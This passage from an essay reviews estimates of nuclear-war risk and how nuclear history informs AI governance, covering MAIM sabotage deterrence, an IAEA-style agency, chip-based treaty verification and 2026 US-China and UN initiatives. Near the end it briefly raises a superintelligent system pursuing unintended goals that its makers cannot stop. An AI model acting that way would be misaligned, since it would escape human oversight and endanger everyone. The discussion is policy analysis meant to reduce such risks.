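Because the record of war and peace contains so little information, some researchers study events that went part of the way to war. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss that has always landed safe side up, but sometimes only after the coin wobbled on its edge. The Concorde airliner had a perfect safety record until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and the aircraft crashed. Its tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on other airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a tank. A count of crashes alone would have missed this danger and ranked Concorde the safest plane in the world.

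Hellman's deliberately rough estimate is that the risk of nuclear war is around 1% a year, or between a third of a percent and 3%. A yearly risk of 10% seems too high, given how long the peace has lasted. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because at that rate the world could probably go about a thousand years without a nuclear war. One major crisis in 66 years implies about 15 in a thousand years, and he doubts the world could survive 15 crises like the Cuban missile crisis.

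The lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. A risk of 0.1% a year over a thousand years is equivalent to a risk of about 6% in each of the 15 crises. Kennedy's estimate was far higher, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the chance of nuclear war at one in 100. If Bundy was right, 15 such crises would carry a total risk of only 14%, and 0.1% a year could easily be too high.

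*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates only the chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false warning. It uses a fault tree, which breaks a disaster into steps and combines their probabilities. A false alarm has to occur, officers have to treat it as serious enough to alert the leader, and the leader has to order a launch before anyone finds the mistake. The estimate for the first step uses American records from 1977 to 1983, which show between 43 and 255 minor alarms a year and either zero or two serious ones.

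Barrett and colleagues ran their model 10,000 times with different assumptions. The median estimated risk was 0.9% a year and the mean 2%, and 90% of results fell between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would never fire on a warning outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3%. The weakest step in the model is the last, which estimates whether a leader would fire on a false warning. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered doing so, in 1995, when Russian radars mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. After a single case with no launch, their formula for rare events still gives an average one in three chance of a launch next time. Much of the estimated risk therefore reflects a lack of evidence about how leaders behave.

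Lundgren estimated the chance of nuclear war over the whole Cold War. For crises, he averaged Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates for 1962, then lowered the result because no war had followed, and arrived at 14% for the Cuban crisis and all the others combined. He put the chance of war from accidents and false alarms at 35%. Together, these gave a 44% chance of nuclear war, or 1.3% a year. The total rose to 61% when he also allowed for a conventional war turning nuclear and for more crises and alarms than actually happened. Halving or doubling seven of the assumptions behind the 44% could move it anywhere from 7% to 91%.

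### Fragile systems or working safeguards?

The most influential event in Lundgren's model is the Soviet false alarm of September 1983. Lundgren treats it as the one time a military command mistook a mishap for an attack, although Stanislav Petrov rejected the warning and his superiors agreed. Without that event, the risk from accidents falls from 35% to 15%, and the total from 44% to about 27%. Lundgren reasons that the system failed and was saved by luck, because Soviet procedures required Petrov to pass the warning on and he broke them. One could equally say that Petrov used his judgement as the Soviet Union intended when it put an experienced officer in that post.

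A long list of near misses does not settle the matter, because every near miss also ended safely. Alan Phillips, an anti-nuclear campaigner whom Lundgren cites, listed 20 mishaps and supposed that there had been about 40 on both sides. He guessed that each had a chance of between 1% and 10% of starting a war. At 10%, the chance of 40 safe endings in a row is

0.9<sup>40</sup> = 1.5%

so that figure is very probably too high. At 1% the chance is 67%, and at 0.1% it is 96%. The first of these would mean that the mishaps together carried a one in three risk of war, and the second a risk of 4%. Counting near misses leaves almost the same uncertainty as counting years.

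A more useful test is what prevented disaster in each case and whether it would do so again. The false alarm of June 1980 is good evidence of a working safeguard, because officers exposed it through a routine check that would probably have worked the next day too. Goldsboro and the U-2 that strayed over Siberia in October 1962 are much better evidence of luck. At Goldsboro, preventing a nuclear explosion depended on one unreliable switch, and no procedure guaranteed that the U-2 would leave Soviet airspace before Soviet and American fighters met.

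Deterrence helps explain why Kennedy and Khrushchev kept looking for ways to avoid fighting, but it was luck that a damaged bomb failed to explode and that a pilot found his way home.

### What forecasters think

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median specialist put the chance of nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people before 2045 at 5%, the median superforecaster put it at 1%, and a sample of the American public put it at 10%. Participants with low estimates often cited the long success of deterrence, so the survey is not independent evidence that deterrence works.

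Individual estimates also varied enormously around the medians. At the Carnegie Endowment's workshops, participants read about imaginary crises in which 25 people had died, and estimated the chance of each further step towards a nuclear attack on an American state. Multiplying these estimates together magnifies disagreement, since five steps at 10% each give a chance of one in 100,000, while five at 1% each give one in 10 billion. For one crisis with China, the highest and lowest answers differed by a factor of about 10<sup>20</sup>. Nuclear specialists disagreed as much as the other participants. Forecasters also cannot learn from past errors, because there has been no nuclear attack since 1945.

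The table converts the main estimates to a yearly risk, with the forecasts spread evenly over 20 years.

| Source | What it estimates | Yearly risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hellman | Major nuclear war from any cause | about 1% |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch on a false warning | 0.9% (median) |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war during the Cold War | 1.3% to 2.1% |
| Williams and colleagues, specialists | 10 million deaths before 2045 | 0.26% |
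| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | 10 million deaths before 2045 | 0.05% |

The near-miss studies give higher figures than the forecasts, partly because Lundgren's covers only the Cold War and the forecasts cover only the future. The forecasts also leave out wars that kill fewer than 10 million people, and the near-miss studies rely on rather pessimistic assumptions where evidence is missing. A risk of between 0.1% and 1% a year is a reasonable guess, though the superforecasters may be right that it is lower. Over an 85-year life, 0.1% a year adds up to about an 8% chance of a nuclear war, and 1% to about 57%. Even someone who believes deterrence was the main reason nuclear war was avoided should therefore want safer warning systems and more time for leaders to decide.

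## What has been borrowed from nuclear history to govern AI

People who want to control artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed three main ideas from nuclear history: deterring a rival, setting up an inspection agency like the IAEA, and tracking a scarce ingredient. Tracking is the most promising, because computer chips can partly fill the role of uranium and plutonium in safeguards. AI deterrence, as proposed, would work very differently from nuclear deterrence and would probably be less stable.

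### Concepts, warnings and bolder options

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI. They cover four problems: handling a new technology in its first years, rivalry between states, international agreements and institutions, and safety rules within a country. Hatz found that the comparison gives researchers concepts, warnings and the confidence to propose something bold, but rarely a template they can copy.

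Stafford and colleagues combined the security dilemma with economists' models of patent races. They found that safety research can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release an immature system sooner. Toby Ord warned that a leading AI laboratory cannot count on a long head start in which to make its system safe, since Soviet spies obtained secrets even from the wartime bomb project. Other researchers cite the Baruch Plan as a reason not to offer rivals a deal that locks in one country's lead, or cite the plan it was based on as a precedent for international ownership of the most dangerous work.

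The works on domestic safety come closest to copying nuclear regulation. They suggest that AI developers, like the operators of nuclear power stations, should have to show in advance that certain risks are below a fixed limit and should report accidents and near misses.

Hatz's review includes only works that explicitly apply nuclear history to AI, so it probably underrepresents people who think the comparison is useless. It is good evidence of how researchers use the comparison, but weaker evidence that they are right to use it.

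### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. A state that alone possessed it might invent new weapons much faster than anyone else, and perhaps disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would watch its AI projects and sabotage any that seemed close to success. They would start with covert damage and cyberattacks. If those failed, they might bomb the data centres where developers train AI. A government that expected this response would not try to gain superintelligence alone.

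The three named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to wreck a project before it can produce a weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, acknowledge the difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain why the threat has to come so early. Suppose a first strike has a chance π of disarming the enemy, failure brings damage *D*, and the attempt itself costs *I*. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

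(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile if the prize is at least about 12. With a 10% chance, the prize must be at least 910. A second-strike capability deters by making the chance of success, π, very small. Under the model's assumptions, the winner of an AI race dominates completely, so the loser cannot retaliate. If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides suffer the full disaster, so waiting is not safe.

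MAIM also reverses Wohlstetter's advice to protect weapons from attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid drastically hardening their AI projects against sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise concludes that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see and sabotage what the other is doing. But a government whose valuable project is easy for an enemy to destroy has a reason to destroy the enemy's project first.

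### Could a rival see it coming?

Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot detect a better algorithm. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. R1 had needed much less money and equipment than comparable American models. Arnold also worries that progress could be too fast for governments to react, and that they would have to watch many laboratories at once. Governments might miss a real bid for dominance, or mistake the purchase of chips for a national cloud service as evidence of one.

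False alarms could be very common even with good intelligence. Suppose one AI project in 50 is a real bid for dominance, and spies correctly identify 90% of the real bids and 90% of the harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 18 of the 20 real bids and 98 of the 980 harmless projects. About 84% of their warnings would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think the threat of sabotage would push governments to accept inspections. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that this is circular. A government would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but would need a convincing threat to get the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja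 are right that poor visibility is not unique to MAIM, but MAIM makes the danger worse in one way, because governments would have to prepare to act on poor information.

### Where is the line?

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that a country could approach superintelligence so gradually that no single step would seem to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose to draw the line at "intelligence recursion", when a huge number of AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They expect this process to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to intervene.

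Abecassis objects that this is roughly the last point at which anyone could react. He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances while still letting people use today's safe applications.

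In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages of AI improving itself may already be visible, because AI systems do so much of the engineering of new ones. If so, the gradual approach that Wildeford and Delaney describe has begun.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can deter too. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a devastating cyberattack, without specifying how devastating, and no enemy has knocked out the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because enemies may not have wanted to. A nationwide blackout is also a sudden event that everyone would recognise, whereas AI companies could approach a line gradually in the ordinary course of business.

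### From cyberattack to war

Sabotage might delay a project without stopping it. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games he knew of, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but never halted them. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. It may therefore decide to continue and risk sabotage.

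To change that calculation, a rival would have to threaten something more valuable than the project, which makes war more likely. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour deterrence over racing but warn that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if better security left missile strikes as the only workable threat. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that even a delay is useful, and that gradual escalation gives both sides chances to negotiate. They want MAIM to hold only for some years, until countries can verify an agreement.

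Nobody knows whether a nuclear power would bomb another's data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state doing so over work that looks harmless, though they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. In March 2026 Iran hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any war (Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The attacks forced all three offline, which shows that such buildings are vulnerable. But Iran was already at war, and neither host country has nuclear weapons. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* explains the strikes as an attempt to hurt America's Gulf allies and use up their air defences, not to stop an AI project.

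The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, which Hendrycks and Khoja chose as their comparison, are a more discouraging precedent. Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium afterwards. MAIM depends on rivals being able to watch each other's projects, and an attack would give the victim a strong reason to hide what was left.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, tries to put a number on MAIM by dividing it into three steps. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay the American project by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down:

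0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 25%

These are one person's guesses, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to work even if each step is more likely than not.

Researchers at RAND have drawn a lesson from the Cold War that is closer to Wohlstetter's. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes resilience and mutual restraint instead of threats of preventive war. A country that can survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to panic about it. It is uncertain whether any country could ride out a rival's superintelligence, but these proposals are safer than MAIM if warnings are often false.

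### An atomic agency for AI

OpenAI's leaders suggested an IAEA for AI in 2023, and many researchers have since examined the idea. Hatz finds that most of them doubt that copying the IAEA directly would work. The table covers each of the IAEA's main functions.

| What the IAEA does | How well it would carry over to AI |
| --- | --- |
| Sets safety standards | Well, though AI changes faster than committees usually work |
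| Does research and shares expertise | Well, if companies release enough information |
| Spreads peaceful technology | Riskily, because people can turn the same AI to harmful uses |
| Keeps accounts and inspects | Perhaps for chips, but poorly for software |
| Reports violations to the Security Council | Badly, because the United States and China both have vetoes |

The IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, and an AI agency that worked the same way would inspect nearly every country except the two leading in AI. The INF Treaty and New START are better models for inspecting those two, because Washington and Moscow accepted each other's inspectors under both treaties.

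An agency could begin with standards and research, which require less intrusion. Several works in Hatz's review suggest dividing the functions among multiple bodies. One might assess the evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, and another might set safety rules, as the United Nations does for airlines.

### Counting chips instead of uranium

Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that inspectors could use those chips to verify a treaty. Such a treaty might require developers to stop training a model once it reached a certain level of skill at cyberattacks. Countries would declare their large data centres, and mechanisms built onto the chips would help show whether a training run followed the rules. Inspectors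 would check that the declared chips were there and that nobody had tampered with them.

Baker compares the likely objections to data centre inspections with what governments accepted in nuclear treaties. Companies and armies would dislike revealing where their data centres are, but nearly all countries declare their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as inspecting nuclear material, or less. Inspections could also begin before the system is complete. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

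Baker finds that the strongest form of each kind of nuclear verification has had no known major failure, whereas weaker versions missed secret plants such as Iraq's. This record is encouraging, but his conclusion depends on preparations that governments had not made in 2023. Engineers would have to develop chip mechanisms that were affordable, secure and able to protect commercial secrets, and governments would have to care much more about the danger than they did then.

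Chips would be harder to inspect than uranium. They are not radioactive, so a hidden store is more difficult to detect. The number needed for a given model can also fall. Suppose a treaty covers any group of 10,000 chips, and better algorithms halve the number needed for the same model each year. After three years, 1,250 chips would be enough, and a developer could stay well below the limit. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, by contrast, stays at roughly eight kilograms. Baker would keep lowering the chip threshold, but each reduction would require inspectors to monitor more ordinary businesses.

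The parallel breaks down after training. A finished model consists of weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors checking the stock against the records would find nothing missing. Running a model still takes chips, but usually far fewer than training it. Verification through chips could therefore help governments prevent a dangerous model from being built, but would do little once the weights had spread.

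Chip-based verification is still the strongest of the three borrowed ideas, because it gives inspectors something physical to count. It also resembles the 1946 plan, under which inspectors would have looked for violations at uranium mines, long before a violator could build a bomb.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what may happen when governments agree on a ban but not on verification. Opened for signature in 1972, it prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside institutes that appeared to do civilian research. Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued. AI resembles biology more than missiles in this respect, because civilian and military work can use much the same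 equipment, as vaccine and weapons laboratories can. The convention may still have strengthened the norm against biological weapons, and most of its members probably never wanted them. A similar promise about AI would be much harder to keep, because nearly every government wants more of it.

### Which differences matter most?

Private companies build the leading AI systems, while governments built the bomb. This difference matters less than critics often suggest, because governments can regulate companies, and nuclear verification already covers private power stations. But it does mean officials may know less than the people they regulate.

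AI has also had no disaster that, like Hiroshima, convinced almost everyone of the danger. This makes agreement harder now. A single disaster could change that, although Hiroshima did not lead the American and Soviet governments to agree on nuclear controls in 1946.

The economic value of AI is a greater obstacle. A country that limits AI may give up better medicine, cheaper software and faster growth, while dismantling a warhead takes away nothing that hospitals or factories need. CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) argues for this reason that comparisons with the wartime bomb project point governments towards the wrong goal. AI has no finish line like the first nuclear test, and countries benefit by using it throughout society.

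The most important difference is probably that AI has no obvious level at which more capability stops helping. Once a country had a second-strike capability, further warheads added little to its security. The superpowers kept building anyway, but they could later accept limits without losing much security. A more capable AI system may be worth having however good the last one was, so a government can't easily say that it has enough.

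If nuclear deterrence survived superintelligence, a country could tolerate being second in AI, much as Oppenheimer's committee thought the United States could tolerate being second to build the hydrogen bomb. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent. Delaney also expects that dozens of warheads might survive an attempt to disable them.

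Rendall and colleagues emphasise that a superintelligent system, unlike a bomb, might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that its makers might be unable to stop it. The country that won the race could then suffer along with everyone else. If leaders believed this, they would have a stronger reason to cooperate than their Cold War predecessors had. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many will instead dismiss the danger as science fiction.

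Some critics think the comparison itself does harm. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says the idea of a winner-take-all race has taken hold in Washington and raises the risk of conflict with China. The missile gap is a good reason to take this seriously, because American leaders built a large force partly to catch up in a race they were winning. Wildeford and Delaney go further and suggest policymakers may need new ideas designed for AI instead of nuclear parallels. Their criticism is convincing for MAIM but much less so for verification, where the nuclear record includes decades of practical experience.

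### Guardrails and compacts in late 2026

The United States and China began with communication, as Washington and Moscow did with the hotline. At a White House summit in September 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "under human control" while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

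Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of their declaration with Putin. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls the guardrails "minimum" rather than "joint", and reports that the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. American officials also said the two leaders wanted people involved in any military decision made with AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

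On 23 November, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate after the United States and the Soviet Union submitted their first drafts, so a year is very short for negotiating any agreement that includes inspections.

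A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks could become the kind of limited first system that Baker recommends, but only if the United States and China, both G20 members, take part.
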